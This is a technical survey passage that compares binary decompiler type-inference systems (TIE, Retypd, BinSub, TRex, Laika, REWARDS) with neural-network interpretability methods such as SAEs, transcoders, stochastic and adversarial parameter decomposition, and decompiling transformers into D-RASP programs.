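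For each variable, TIE keeps an upper bound, the most general type still possible, and a lower bound, the most specific one. In the function with `buf`, `out` and `c`, the program calls `strlen`, which returns an unsigned integer, and stores the result at the address in `out`. It later reads that number back, subtracts one and stores the result in `c`. TIE's rule for subtraction introduces a helper type γ:

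$$\text{type(number)} \le \gamma, \qquad \gamma \le \text{type}(c), \qquad \gamma \le \text{32-bit number}$$

Since the number is an unsigned integer, `c` must be an unsigned integer or something more general. No instruction tightens the upper bound, so TIE reports a range from "unsigned integer" to "32-bit value". When printing C, TIE uses the lower bound unless that bound is a contradiction, so it prints `c` as `unsigned int`. For `buf` and `out`, the two bounds are the same, and TIE gets all three types right.

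Lee and colleagues tested TIE on 87 programs from coreutils, a collection of basic Unix commands. The types it inferred were 38% closer to the source types than those of Hex-Rays when TIE passed type information between functions, and 28% closer when it didn't. Some of the mismatches with the source types came from mistakes in the programs. In one case, a programmer had stored the unsigned result of `strlen` in a signed variable, so the declared type contradicted the evidence.

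TIE does not support recursive types, so it cannot recover the type of a linked list like Mycroft's. It also uses subtyping only for some instructions, and still treats the two types as equal when one variable is simply copied to another.

### Why copying is not equality

The assignment `x = y` copies a value from `y` to `x`, so `x` must be able to hold whatever `y` can hold. But `x` may also receive other kinds of values from elsewhere. A solver that treats the assignment as an equation ignores this direction and applies everything it infers about `x` to `y` as well.

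Smith (2024), in *BinSub*, gives an example of the damage. A program calls `f(NULL, 0)`, where `f` takes a pointer and an integer. Both arguments are zero in machine code, so an optimizing compiler sets `eax` to zero once and passes it twice. In effect, the program assigns `eax` to each of the two parameters. Smith (2025), in slides also titled *BinSub*, sets out the two ways to write the constraints, with `p1` and `p2` for the parameters:

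| Evidence | Symmetric constraints | One-way constraints |
|---|---|---|
| `eax` passed as the first argument | type(`eax`) = type(`p1`) | type(`eax`) ≤ type(`p1`) |
| `eax` passed as the second argument | type(`eax`) = type(`p2`) | type(`eax`) ≤ type(`p2`) |
| what `f` expects | `p1` = pointer, `p2` = integer | `p1` ≤ pointer, `p2` ≤ integer |

Symmetric constraints make the types of `p1` and `p2` both equal to the type of `eax`, and therefore to each other. Since one is a pointer and the other is an integer, the solver can only give both parameters the type "anything". One-way constraints don't connect `p1` to `p2`. The zero in `eax` must still serve as both a pointer and an integer, but this affects only the type of `eax`, so the parameters keep their types.

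In a large program, a wrong merge can cause incorrect types far from where it happened. In *Polymorphic Type Inference for Machine Code*, Noonan, Loginov and Cok (2016) give the example of `push ecx`, a common instruction that compilers use just to reserve four bytes of stack. If an analysis wrongly treats `ecx` as a parameter, unification gives the same type to whatever values happened to be in `ecx` at every call to that function. In their early experiments with unification, Noonan and colleagues kept adding special rules to prevent such merges, until the rules made up a disproportionately large part of the analysis. They then switched to one-way constraints for copies as well.

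### Retypd: recursive and polymorphic types

The resulting system, Retypd, combines subtyping with the recursive types that TIE lacks. In one test case, a function walks to the end of a linked list and closes the file whose descriptor is stored in the last record. Retypd recovers a struct with a pointer to the same struct at offset 0 and an integer at offset 4. It also labels the integer as a file descriptor, because the function passes it to the standard routine `close`. The compiler had reused the parameter's stack slot for the descriptor, but this did not affect the result.

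Retypd also handles polymorphic functions, which work with more than one type. The standard example is `malloc`, which reserves a block of memory and returns its address. One caller may store a list record in the block and another an image. Smith explains that if `malloc` had a single return type, every heap pointer in the program would acquire the fields of every other. Retypd instead infers a general description of each function and fills it in separately at each call. The description for `malloc` is "for any type τ, takes a size and returns a pointer to τ".

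Subtyping also causes a problem with pointers, which Noonan and colleagues show with two short programs:

```
first program        second program
p = q                p = q
*p = x               *q = x
y = *q               y = *p
```

Both programs copy `x` to `y` through memory, so the solver should derive type(`x`) ≤ type(`y`) in each. The assignment `p = q` gives type(`q`) ≤ type(`p`). The solver would then need to infer that what `p` points to is a subtype of what `q` points to in the first program, and the reverse in the second. A rule that covers both programs has to make the two pointed-to types equal, which brings back symmetric merging for everything behind a pointer.

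Retypd avoids this by giving each pointer two types, one for values the program stores through it and one for values it loads. For any pointer, the store type must be a subtype of the load type. When the program copies `q` to `p`, the load types follow the direction of the copy and the store types go the other way. In the first program, this gives the chain

$$\text{type}(x) \le p.\text{store} \le q.\text{store} \le q.\text{load} \le \text{type}(y)$$

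A similar chain works for the second program. The split also lets Retypd mark a pointer parameter `const`, C's word for data that the function does not change, if the function loads through the pointer but never stores through it. Retypd recovered 98% of the `const` marks on parameters in the original source code.

Noonan and colleagues tested Retypd on 160 programs. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 4 (the maximum error), the types it inferred were an average of 0.54 from the source types. On coreutils alone the average was 0.51, compared with 1.58 for TIE's static analysis. Outsiders have had difficulty checking these figures. Bosamiya and colleagues could not obtain TIE or Retypd, and the public reproduction of Retypd they tried failed on even small examples.

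### BinSub: the same reasoning with simpler machinery

Retypd's solver turns the constraints into a pushdown system, a state machine with a stack, and adds transitions until the system represents every subtype relation that follows from the constraints. In the worst case, the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of constraints in a function.

Smith noticed that algebraic subtyping, a recent method for high-level languages, already had most of what Retypd needed. The resulting algorithm, BinSub, keeps a list of lower bounds and a list of upper bounds for each unknown type. Whenever it adds a bound to one list, it checks that bound against every bound on the other. These checks can produce further constraints, which it handles in the same way.

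Suppose a program adds one to the number in a list record and stores the result back. The sum has "32-bit integer" as a lower bound. Storing the sum in the record adds the field's type as an upper bound. The integer bound therefore also applies to the field and to any variable that later loads the field. When no new constraints appear, BinSub combines each variable's bounds into one type, removes redundant parts with standard algorithms for simplifying state machines, and converts the result to C. Smith sketches a proof that BinSub can derive any subtype relation that Retypd can.

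Smith compared BinSub with the version of Retypd in angr, an open-source binary analysis framework, on 1,568 functions. BinSub took 0.024 seconds per function on average and Retypd took 1.51, so BinSub was 63 times faster. Their accuracy was almost the same, with average distances of 1.67 and 1.68 from the source types. These distances are not comparable with Retypd's 0.54, because the programs and the details of the measure differed.

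The speed-up varied a lot between functions. The average time saved per function was 87–88%, or roughly an eightfold speed-up, so functions on which Retypd was especially slow must account for much of the figure of 63. The comparison also left out functions that either method failed to finish within a minute. BinSub failed on 43 and Retypd on 161, with 19 functions common to both. Most of the remaining functions were small, with a median of 18 constraints.

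### TRex: recording behavior before choosing a type

These systems improved the solver but still aimed to recover the types in the source code. Bosamiya and colleagues argue that this is often impossible, so they designed TRex to find types that fit the program's behavior instead. TRex mostly uses structural types, which list what the program has been observed to do with a value: the sizes it copies, the operations it applies, what the value points to, and what lies at fixed distances from it.

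Structural types help when the only evidence is that a program adds something to a 64-bit value. In C, that value could be a signed integer, an unsigned integer or a pointer. Labeling it `int64_t` rules out a pointer without evidence. A label that records only the size, such as `undefined64`, discards the fact that the program performed an addition, and later phases would have to examine the code again to recover it. A structural type records "supports 64-bit addition" and leaves all three possibilities open. Noonan and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with Retypd, which converts its types to C only at the end because doing so earlier lost too much precision.

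TRex's test case is a function that follows a linked list to its end and returns the number in the last record. Each record holds a four-byte integer, four bytes of padding and an eight-byte pointer to the next record. In simplified form, the machine code does this:

```
next = *(n + 8)              load eight bytes
while next is not zero:
    n = next
    next = *(n + 8)          load eight bytes
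return *(n)                  load four bytes
```

Bosamiya and colleagues ran Binary Ninja 3.5, Ghidra 11.0 and Hex-Rays 8.3 on the stripped code. All three recognized that `n` was a pointer, but none found the struct. Binary Ninja described `n` as a pointer to a signed integer, Ghidra as a pointer to four bytes of unknown type, and Hex-Rays as a pointer to an unsigned integer. Ghidra has a command that looks for a struct if the user suspects one. It found the fields but missed that the second one points to another struct of the same type.

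TRex starts by converting the code to its own intermediate language and then to SSA form. It then works in five phases:

1. **Primitive analysis** goes through the instructions and adds each observed operation to the types of the values involved. It also merges types where the code requires it. Because the loop copies `next` to `n`, the two get the same type, an eight-byte value that the program uses as an address.
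2. **Colocation analysis** looks for values that the program reaches from the same base address. Here it finds a four-byte value at `n` and an eight-byte value at `n + 8`.
3. **Aggregate analysis** groups these values into a struct. The value at offset 8 has the same type as `n`, so the struct contains a pointer to itself. TRex stores types as a graph, so this recursion is just a loop in the graph and needs no special search.
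4. **Type rounding** replaces each list of operations with the nearest C type. The program only widens the four-byte value by filling the extra bits with zeros, so TRex chooses an unsigned integer.
5. **Nominal-type reconstruction** gives the structs names and prints them. The result is a struct `t1` with a `uint32_t` called `field_0` and a `t1*` called `field_8`.

The struct is right except that the source declared the integer as signed, and nothing in the function depends on its sign. When Bosamiya and colleagues turned off the second and third phases, TRex printed a pointer to an unsigned integer, the same answer as Hex-Rays. The other decompilers also missed the struct when the pointer came first, so the order of the fields didn't cause their failure.

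TRex partly departs from the line of work from TIE to BinSub by returning to merging types when the program copies a value, though not when it adds two values. Two design features probably limit the harm. If a merge combines integer and pointer behavior, TRex can keep both and print a union. It also analyzes each function separately, so a bad merge cannot spread to the callers.

Bosamiya and colleagues also left out polymorphism, which they had found useful only in a few toy examples. Noonan and colleagues considered it essential for real progress. The disagreement is hard to settle from TRex's results, because polymorphism matters most when types pass between functions, and TRex doesn't pass them yet. TRex still scored higher on 123 of 125 test programs than Ghidra, which does pass types between functions.

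### Why rounding is hard

If a program multiplies a value, TRex can reasonably assume that the value also supports division, because no basic C type allows one without the other. Rounding adds such operations until the type matches a C type or a union of several. The aim is to use as few C types as possible while covering everything the program did. Let $b$ list the observed operations with a 1 for each, let $A$ show which operations each C type supports, and let $x$ have a 1 for each type in the union. TRex then looks for the $x$ with the fewest 1s such that

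$$A x \ge b$$

Bosamiya and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly as the number of available types grows. Their proof uses set cover, the NP-hard problem of finding the fewest sets in a given collection that together contain every element. They turn any set cover problem into a rounding problem by treating each element as an operation and each set as a type, so a fast method for rounding would also solve set cover quickly.

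TRex instead uses an approximation that starts with a union of all the C types and repeatedly removes the one with the most operations, as long as the rest still cover the evidence. This doesn't always give the shortest answer. Suppose type W supports addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, type X supports only the first two, and type Y only the last two. If the program applies all four operations to a value, W alone is enough, but the method removes W first and returns a union of X and Y. Bosamiya and colleagues found that the approximation works well enough for C, which has few basic types.

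### Assumptions that users can switch off

Rounding goes beyond the evidence, and so do many other steps. An analysis that never went beyond the evidence would be nearly useless. It couldn't continue past a function call, because no general method can determine whether the called function returns. TRex relies on the tool that supplies its input to settle such questions, and its conclusions are guaranteed to be correct only if that input is correct.

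TRex also makes about 15 assumptions of its own. For example, it assumes that the stack pointer is back at its expected position after a call, which could be false if the called function has corrupted memory. Each assumption has a switch, so an analyst can turn off any assumption that is misleading for a particular program and run TRex again. Another switch makes TRex prefer signed integers when the evidence doesn't show whether an integer is signed, as in the linked-list example.

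### Describing neural units by their readers and writers

Researchers usually label an SAE latent by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. TRex's design suggests first recording which parts of the network write to a unit and which read it, and attaching a human label last. This is only an inference from the comparison, though some interpretability methods already define units by the later computation that uses them.

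For a latent in the residual stream, the record could list the earlier neurons and attention heads that increase or decrease it and the later ones that respond to it. Retypd's separate types for loads and stores are a reason to keep the two lists separate. Suppose two latents are both active on French text, but later components use one to predict accented letters and the other to choose the reply's language. If a researcher labels both "French" at the start, anyone who relies on the labels will miss this difference, just as a decompiler that assigns `int64_t` too early rules out a pointer.

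Two later components that read the same latent don't necessarily compute the same thing. Merging their outputs into one unit because they share an input would repeat the mistake with `f(NULL, 0)`.

Operations in a network give weaker evidence about type. An `xor` suggests an integer and a load requires an address, but most operations in a transformer are weighted sums, which accept any direction in activation space. They are more like `add`, which leaves several types possible. Most weights are also not exactly zero, so nearly every latent slightly affects nearly every later component, and researchers would have to decide how large an effect counts as use.

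Attention may offer a sharper distinction, because an attention head uses some of the information in the residual stream to choose which tokens to read from and copies other information from those tokens. This is similar to the difference between an address and the data stored there, so "used to choose where to read" and "used as content" could be a first pair of types for latents.

Choosing a label would then be a form of rounding, but a harder one than in TRex. C has a small set of basic types, each with a known list of operations, while English has a vast number of possible labels. Nobody has listed what a network must do with a latent before "French" is the right label for it.

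The switches may be the easiest part of TRex to copy. An interpretability tool might ignore weak connections, leave out the part of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct, or give latents in neighboring layers the same label because they are active together. If the tool recorded which labels depend on each of these choices, a researcher could switch one off and see which labels change.

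## Defining neural units by the computation that uses them

A standard SAE learns only from the values a layer stores. Other interpretability methods also analyze the computation, much as type inference analyzes instructions.

A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing one set of activations. Each latent therefore connects a direction the layer reads with a direction it writes. In a cross-layer transcoder, one latent can contribute to the predicted outputs of several layers.

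A transcoder is still a substitute for the layer, and usually a much wider one. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that it can perform computations that the original layer could not. It may therefore produce the right output in a different way, just as pseudocode can return the right answers but implement a different algorithm.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition avoids the substitute by splitting up the network's own weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* with the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact may be spread across many neurons and several layers, but together they form one direction in parameter space, where each weight in the network is a coordinate. Changing the weights along that direction should alter the output when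 the network uses the fact, and not otherwise.

The pieces, called parameter components, have to meet three requirements. Faithfulness means that they add up to the original weights. Minimality means that the network needs as few of them as possible for any one input. Simplicity means that each component spans as few layers and has as low a rank as possible (a matrix's rank is the number of independent directions its outputs can span). Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as a single component.

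Braun and colleagues' attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on a given input. It keeps the *k* components with the highest estimates and trains them to reproduce the output on their own. APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, up to a small error, but it was impractical for anything larger. Every component needed as much memory as the whole network, and the user had to guess *k* in advance. Gradients are also often a poor guide to what the network would do without a component.

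Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, set out to fix these problems. Their method, SPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

A subcomponent has one read direction, $V_c$, and one write direction, $U_c$. For an activation $x$, it contributes $U_c (V_c \cdot x)$ to the matrix's output. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which lets SPD separate computations in superposition.

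SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with an actual test. Small auxiliary networks predict the causal importance $g_c$ of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (fully needed). SPD then ablates the less important subcomponents, meaning that it removes them partly or completely, by multiplying each one by a mask:

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c$$

Here $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 is always fully present, while one with an importance of 0 can be anywhere between fully present and absent. Training requires the output to stay the same with the masked weights and penalizes high importance values, so a subcomponent can keep a high importance only if the output depends on it.

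A made-up example shows why the masks have to vary. Suppose a layer copies a vector of two numbers, and the data contain only three vectors, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A decomposition could have one subcomponent for each vector, which reads and writes in that vector's direction, plus an extra component that subtracts half of the input so that the sum equals the original weights. On the input (1, 0), the matching subcomponent alone returns exactly (1, 0), so this looks like a perfect decomposition with one active subcomponent per input.

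If the subcomponent for (−0.5, 0.87) is also left on, it reads −0.5 and adds (0.25, −0.43), so the output becomes (1.25, −0.43). Random masks expose this mistake because they leave supposedly unimportant subcomponents partly on. A decomposition that passes this test has two subcomponents, one for each coordinate, and most inputs need both.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran a similar test on a toy model with an added layer that copies a two-number vector. SPD used only two of the subcomponents available for that layer. APD could not decompose this model correctly.

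Another toy model uses 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions. The two methods disagreed about the matrix that carries the neurons' results back to the residual stream. APD split it into 100 components, roughly one per function, while SPD treated it as one block of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that a badly chosen *k* had led APD to the wrong answer, and SPD's pieces did match the network's weights more closely. But the researchers had been unsure beforehand which answer was right, even though they used the model because its mechanisms were supposed to be known.

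### Adversarial ablation

Random masks mostly test typical combinations, so they can miss a rare one that does a lot of damage. When the researchers moved on to language models, they found that training with random masks alone still left combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents whose removal made the output worse than random guessing.

Their next method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds an adversary, an optimizer that adjusts the $r_c$ values step by step to make the output as wrong as possible while the decomposition is trained to withstand it. Because every combination must be harmless, VPD also has to count subcomponents that cancel each other out as important. If two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output.

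*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes two other changes. VPD stores any difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents as an extra component, so everything adds up exactly to the original weights. This extra component must be removable on every input. VPD also adds a penalty that rises slightly faster than the frequency with which a subcomponent is important. Without this penalty, training would not encourage splitting a subcomponent that does one job on some inputs and an unrelated job on others.

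An adversary can also be too strong. In superposition, each inactive computation adds a little interference, and much of it normally cancels out. An adversary that could tune its choices to a single input could keep the interference that pushes one way and remove the rest, making even a sound decomposition look broken. In evaluations, the researchers therefore make the adversary use the same $r_c$ values for a whole batch of inputs. They have not settled how much robustness a decomposition needs.

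### VPD on a small language model

The researchers tested VPD on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on ordinary text. They gave its 24 attention and MLP matrices 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use after training. On average, 205 of these were important for any one token.

The table shows the model's text-prediction loss (lower is better) when VPD's subcomponents replace the original matrices, without the extra component. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

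| Subcomponents kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones in full, others by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The language model still works with only the important subcomponents, but it predicts no better than the original did early in training. This is not bad by the field's standards. The only comparable figure the researchers found was 10%, for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents, though the measure is hard to compare across models.

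Adversarially chosen ablations changed the model's predictions much more. The KL divergence between the original and ablated models' predictions, which is zero when they are identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimization, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Some combinations of subcomponents that VPD labels unimportant therefore matter a great deal.

The researchers compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders trained on the same model, replacing all four MLP layers at once. VPD had a lower loss for a given number of active pieces under all three ways of counting them, but it had been trained to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained to match each layer's activations. When the researchers gave the methods matching objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although it performed better when the test differed from the training objective.

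VPD's subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents. The researchers showed a language model several passages on which a unit was active, plus one "intruder" on which it was not, and asked the model to find the intruder. VPD scored competitively with transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than transcoders trained on the final output. These results depended on ignoring importance values below 0.1, because including them made the scores much worse.

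VPD has a clearer advantage on feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones. The researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times that of the main run, and the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, that number grew roughly in line with dictionary size. VPD resists splitting because, as with the cheating decomposition in the example above, the extra pieces spoil the output whenever a mask leaves them on.

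### Following and editing the pieces

Each subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix, so VPD can separate the two uses of information suggested earlier as the first two types for latents. Subcomponents of the query and key matrices help determine which positions an attention head reads from, while those of the value and output matrices carry the content.

One case study examines the text `< u , v`, after which the model gives the closing bracket `>` a probability of 0.547. In the second layer, two key subcomponents at `<` help the position of `v` attend to `<`. One is active on nearly every token and favors recent positions, and the other responds mainly to punctuation and spacing. Eight value subcomponents at `<` supply the content, and three of them are fairly specific to angle brackets. The third layer then uses some of this content in a query for an opening bracket.

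Removing the second layer's attention output subcomponents at `v` from the original model cut the probability of `>` to 0.015. The researchers then made the same removal in their extracted circuit. Under simple ablation, with everything outside the circuit switched off, the probability stayed near 1, which made the layer look irrelevant. Under adversarial masks, it fell to 0.021, close to the original model's result. Simple ablation can therefore make a circuit look smaller than it is. Here it pointed to a circuit of 14 subcomponents, which failed completely under adversarial masks.

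The researchers also edited the model by hand so that it would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as `:o`. They chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons and replaced its write direction with one that strongly promotes the token `o`. The edit worked, which supports their interpretation of the subcomponent.

The researchers compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard technique that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. A LoRA trained on 947 examples did better than the hand edit, with fewer side effects both near the emoticons and across the whole dataset. One trained on 10 examples was better near the emoticons but not across the dataset. The researchers acknowledge that they picked this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it.

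### Translating a transformer into a program

VPD can show which subcomponents influence which others, but nobody can run the resulting graph as a program, so computing the output still requires the original network. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova et al., 2026) extracts runnable programs from small transformers trained in the usual way. The programs are written in RASP, a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Earlier attempts to recover RASP programs mostly used networks that researchers had built from such programs.

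The target language, D-RASP, starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which record the token at each position and the position itself. A program can do four things with variables:

- `select` scores how well an earlier position matches the current one.
- `aggregate` uses those scores to average a variable over positions, as an attention head does.
- An element-wise operation transforms each position separately, as an MLP does.
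- `project` turns a variable into scores for the next token.

The translation relies on the fact that the residual stream is a sum. At the start, the stream at position $i$ is $x_i = E t_i + P p_i$, where $t_i$ and $p_i$ are the values of `token` and `pos`, and $E$ and $P$ are the network's embedding matrices. An attention head scores two positions with a matrix $M$, the product of its query and key weights. Multiplying out the score gives four terms:

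$$x_i^\top M x_j = t_i^\top (E^\top M E)\, t_j + t_i^\top (E^\top M P)\, p_j + p_i^\top (P^\top M E)\, t_j + p_i^\top (P^\top M P)\, p_j$$

Each term becomes one `select` line. The matrix $E^\top M E$ has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so a reader can look up how strongly one token attends to another. It doesn't depend on the stream's arbitrary coordinates. The head's output becomes two new variables, an average of tokens and an average of positions. Repeating this for every layer gives a program that behaves exactly like the transformer.

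There is one obstacle. Before each attention and MLP layer, a step called layer normalization divides the stream by the standard deviation of its numbers. This deviation depends on all the variables together, so their effects no longer separate. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a fixed scale $\gamma'$ can take the place of the variable one:

$$\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (x-\bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta$$

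The proof that the translation is exact assumes that the two sides are equal. In practice, the method trains $\gamma'$ to change the model's predictions as little as possible and then checks whether the model still behaves the same. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned language models to meet this assumption with little loss of performance. But for some of their own small models, no fixed scale worked well enough.

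### Pruning 16 million lines

The full program grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a model with four attention heads per layer, each head creates a new version of every existing variable, which multiplies the number of variables by five. The method also splits each MLP into separate functions of single variables, which doubles the number. The two initial variables become 20 after one layer and 2,000 after three. Each head in the fourth layer then needs a `select` line for every pair of variables, or 4 million lines. For one such model, which finds the most frequent character in a string, the full program has 16,201,616 lines.

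Huang and colleagues prune a program of this size in stages, starting with whole groups of lines, and never write it out in full. Each candidate connection gets a gate that can switch it off, and training penalizes both open gates and changes in the model's predictions. For the model that finds the most frequent character, pruning leaves three lines.

The method then tries to replace the remaining matrices and functions with simple primitives from a library, such as "the key equals the query". It accepts a replacement only if the program still matches the model. When no primitive fits a matrix, the method looks for a sparse matrix with whole-number entries. If an element-wise operation has no match, a person can study its inputs and outputs.

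One of the extracted programs comes from a model that copies a list in which no number appears twice. Slightly simplified, it reads:

```
s1 = select(key=pos, query=pos, key == query - 1)
a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
s2 = select(key=a1, query=token, key == query)
a2 = aggregate(s2, token)
prediction = softmax(project(a2) + bias)
```

The first two lines store the preceding token at every position. Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has just written 14. The third line looks for a position whose preceding token is 14, and the fourth retrieves the token there, which is 23. Special rules start the copy at the right place, and the bias ends it when there is nothing left to retrieve. Interpretability researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models, but here the method produced it automatically.

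### When decompilation fails

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program agrees with the model on at least 90% of inputs. To agree on an input, the program must make the same prediction as the model at every position that counted in training.

They trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that transformers generalize to longer inputs on tasks that a short RASP program can solve. If so, models that generalize should be the ones that yield short programs. The results mostly agree:

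| Tasks | Models generalize to longer inputs | Decompilation succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 algorithmic tasks | yes | 8 of 8 |
| 3 algorithmic tasks | no | 0 of 3 |
| 14 formal languages | yes | 9 of 14 |
| 3 formal languages | no | 0 of 3 |

The formal languages are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as correctly nested brackets, and the model has to predict which symbols may come next. Layer normalization was the obstacle in the five that failed despite generalizing.

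The pattern has exceptions. When Huang and colleagues retrained models with different random seeds, they could decompile two of the ten models trained on one task, even though none of the ten generalized.

The other models may have failed only because a short program cannot imitate their erratic behavior on long inputs. To check this, Huang and colleagues took six models that were almost perfect on the training lengths but poor on longer ones, and required a match only on the training lengths. Three of the six became decompilable. The other three did not, so a model can solve a task almost perfectly without containing a program that this method can find.

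### How close this is to type inference

D-RASP has something like a type system. Every variable derived from `token` by averaging still has one entry per token in the vocabulary, and every average of `pos` still has one per position. Attention passes these types along, as a `mov` instruction passes a type from one register to another. The types can be determined from the network's structure, without running it on an input. Huang and colleagues reached this design through theoretical work on transformers, so its resemblance to type inference arose independently of decompiler research.

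The parallel is weaker for MLPs. We can infer something about a value from the instruction that produced it, such as `xor`, but the output of an MLP is at first an ordinary activation vector with no type of its own. It gets an interpretable type only if a primitive fits or its later uses make its meaning clear. The search for primitives resembles the rounding of structural types in TRex, but TRex can fall back on a union when no single type fits. D-RASP has no similar fallback for a model that fails the layer-norm test, so the user gets no program.

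VPD does not assign types. Its read and write directions are closer to a list of the instructions that access a variable than to a type, and its masks test whether the network needs a subcomponent, not which kinds of operation the subcomponent supports. Researchers could group subcomponents by the matrices and other subcomponents they interact with and treat the groups as types, but this idea is only an inference from the comparison with decompilers.

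Neither method offers the kind of guarantee that a decompiler can. TRex's conclusions hold for every run of the program if its input and assumptions are correct. VPD's pieces are guaranteed to add up to the original weights, but its claims about which pieces matter are supported only by tests on sampled inputs and masks. D-RASP's proof covers the unpruned program, which is far too long to read. The pruned program has to match the model on only 90% of inputs, so it could be wrong about the cases an analyst is looking for.

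Both also used models much smaller than current language models. The D-RASP models had at most four layers and learned one task each. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model could be a simple program, though it might contain simple programs for particular tasks. VPD has handled a general language model, but it needs a large auxiliary network to predict causal importance. The dimensions listed in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* imply that this network has about 540 million parameters, roughly eight times as many as the model it analyzes.

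## Recovering structure from run-time data

VPD and D-RASP start from a network's weights, but both use sample inputs to decide which pieces matter. Most of the decompiler methods described so far need no inputs because they work from the code alone. Other methods run the program and record what happens in memory. SAEs are more like these methods, since they learn only from the activations a network produces on a collection of text.

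### Laika: sorting the objects in memory

Laika is the binary analysis tool most similar to an SAE. *Digging for Data Structures* (Cozzie, Stratton and colleagues, 2008) introduced it to find data structures without analyzing any code. Laika takes a snapshot of a running program's memory and sorts the objects in it into classes.

Laika first replaces each machine word (four or eight bytes) with one of four labels: "address" (a value that points into the heap or stack), "zero", "string" or "data". Two records of the same type may hold very different numbers, but their label sequences should be similar. Laika then treats each pointer's target as the likely start of an object, which can extend no further than the start of the next object.

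Finally, it searches for the most probable set of classes. With $M$ for the memory snapshot, $\omega$ for the list of classes and $X$ for the positions of the objects, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\omega, X \mid M) \;\propto\; p(M \mid \omega, X)\; p(X \mid \omega)\; p(\omega)$$

The first factor measures how well the classes predict the labels in the snapshot. It allows for some mismatches, since an integer can happen to look like an address. The second is 0 if any objects overlap and 1 otherwise. The third gets smaller with each additional class, so it favors short lists.

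The first and third factors often conflict. In a binary tree, each internal node contains two addresses, while each leaf contains two zeros. A separate class for leaves improves the fit a little for every leaf, but the penalty for adding the class is fixed. Cozzie and colleagues explain that Laika would keep a single class for about 10 objects but would probably create two for 100. The source code has one type in both cases, so more data can lead Laika to the wrong answer.

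An SAE's loss also trades fit against simplicity, but it penalizes the active latents on each input, not the size of the dictionary, which researchers choose in advance. An SAE can describe one activation with several latents, whereas Laika puts each object in exactly one class.

Cozzie and colleagues tested Laika on seven Linux programs. On average, two objects in the same Laika class had the same real type 68% of the time, and two objects of the same real type were in the same Laika class 65% of the time. These figures rose to 80% and 70% when the researchers gave Laika the size and location of every object. On the program with the most objects, about 21,000, Laika scored 52% and 49% from the snapshot alone.

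Much of the difficulty came from the data. Active objects filled only 45% of the heap on average, and the rest was padding, freed memory and unused space. Only 30% of objects contained a pointer. Laika had to classify the others mostly by which objects pointed to them, so misclassifying one object could lead it to misclassify others.

The classes were still good enough to recognize malware. Cozzie and colleagues ran Laika on pairs of snapshots and measured how often objects from both ended up in the same class. This method identified three malware families without error on a few dozen test samples. The paper's accuracy figures of over 99% are estimates from its model, not test results.

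### REWARDS: spreading types from known calls

A snapshot doesn't show what the program does with a value. *Automatic Reverse Engineering of Data Structures from Binary Execution* (Lin, Zhang and Xu, 2010) addresses this with REWARDS, a tool that follows each instruction as the program runs. REWARDS starts from anchors, which are points in the run where the types are already known, and spreads these types to other variables.

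The anchors, which Lin and colleagues call "type sinks", include system calls (requests to the operating system) and calls to standard library functions. The version of Linux the researchers used had 289 system calls, and its C library had 2,016 functions. Some instructions, such as floating-point addition, are also anchors because they work on only one type.

In one example, a program has a global struct with a process ID and a 16-byte text buffer. The program gets its process ID through a system call, stores it in the struct, and copies "hello world" into the buffer with `strcpy`. When the system call returns, REWARDS labels the value in `eax` as a process ID, then gives the same label to the global address where the program stores it. REWARDS infers from the call to `strcpy` that both arguments point to text, and traces one of them back to a local variable.

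To work backward like this, REWARDS stores, for each byte of memory, the types found so far, the other locations that must have the same type, and the time the current variable was created. If a later function reuses the same stack address, the creation time will differ, so REWARDS won't give the old variable's type to the new one. When a variable disappears before its type is known, REWARDS logs it and tries again to find its type after the run.

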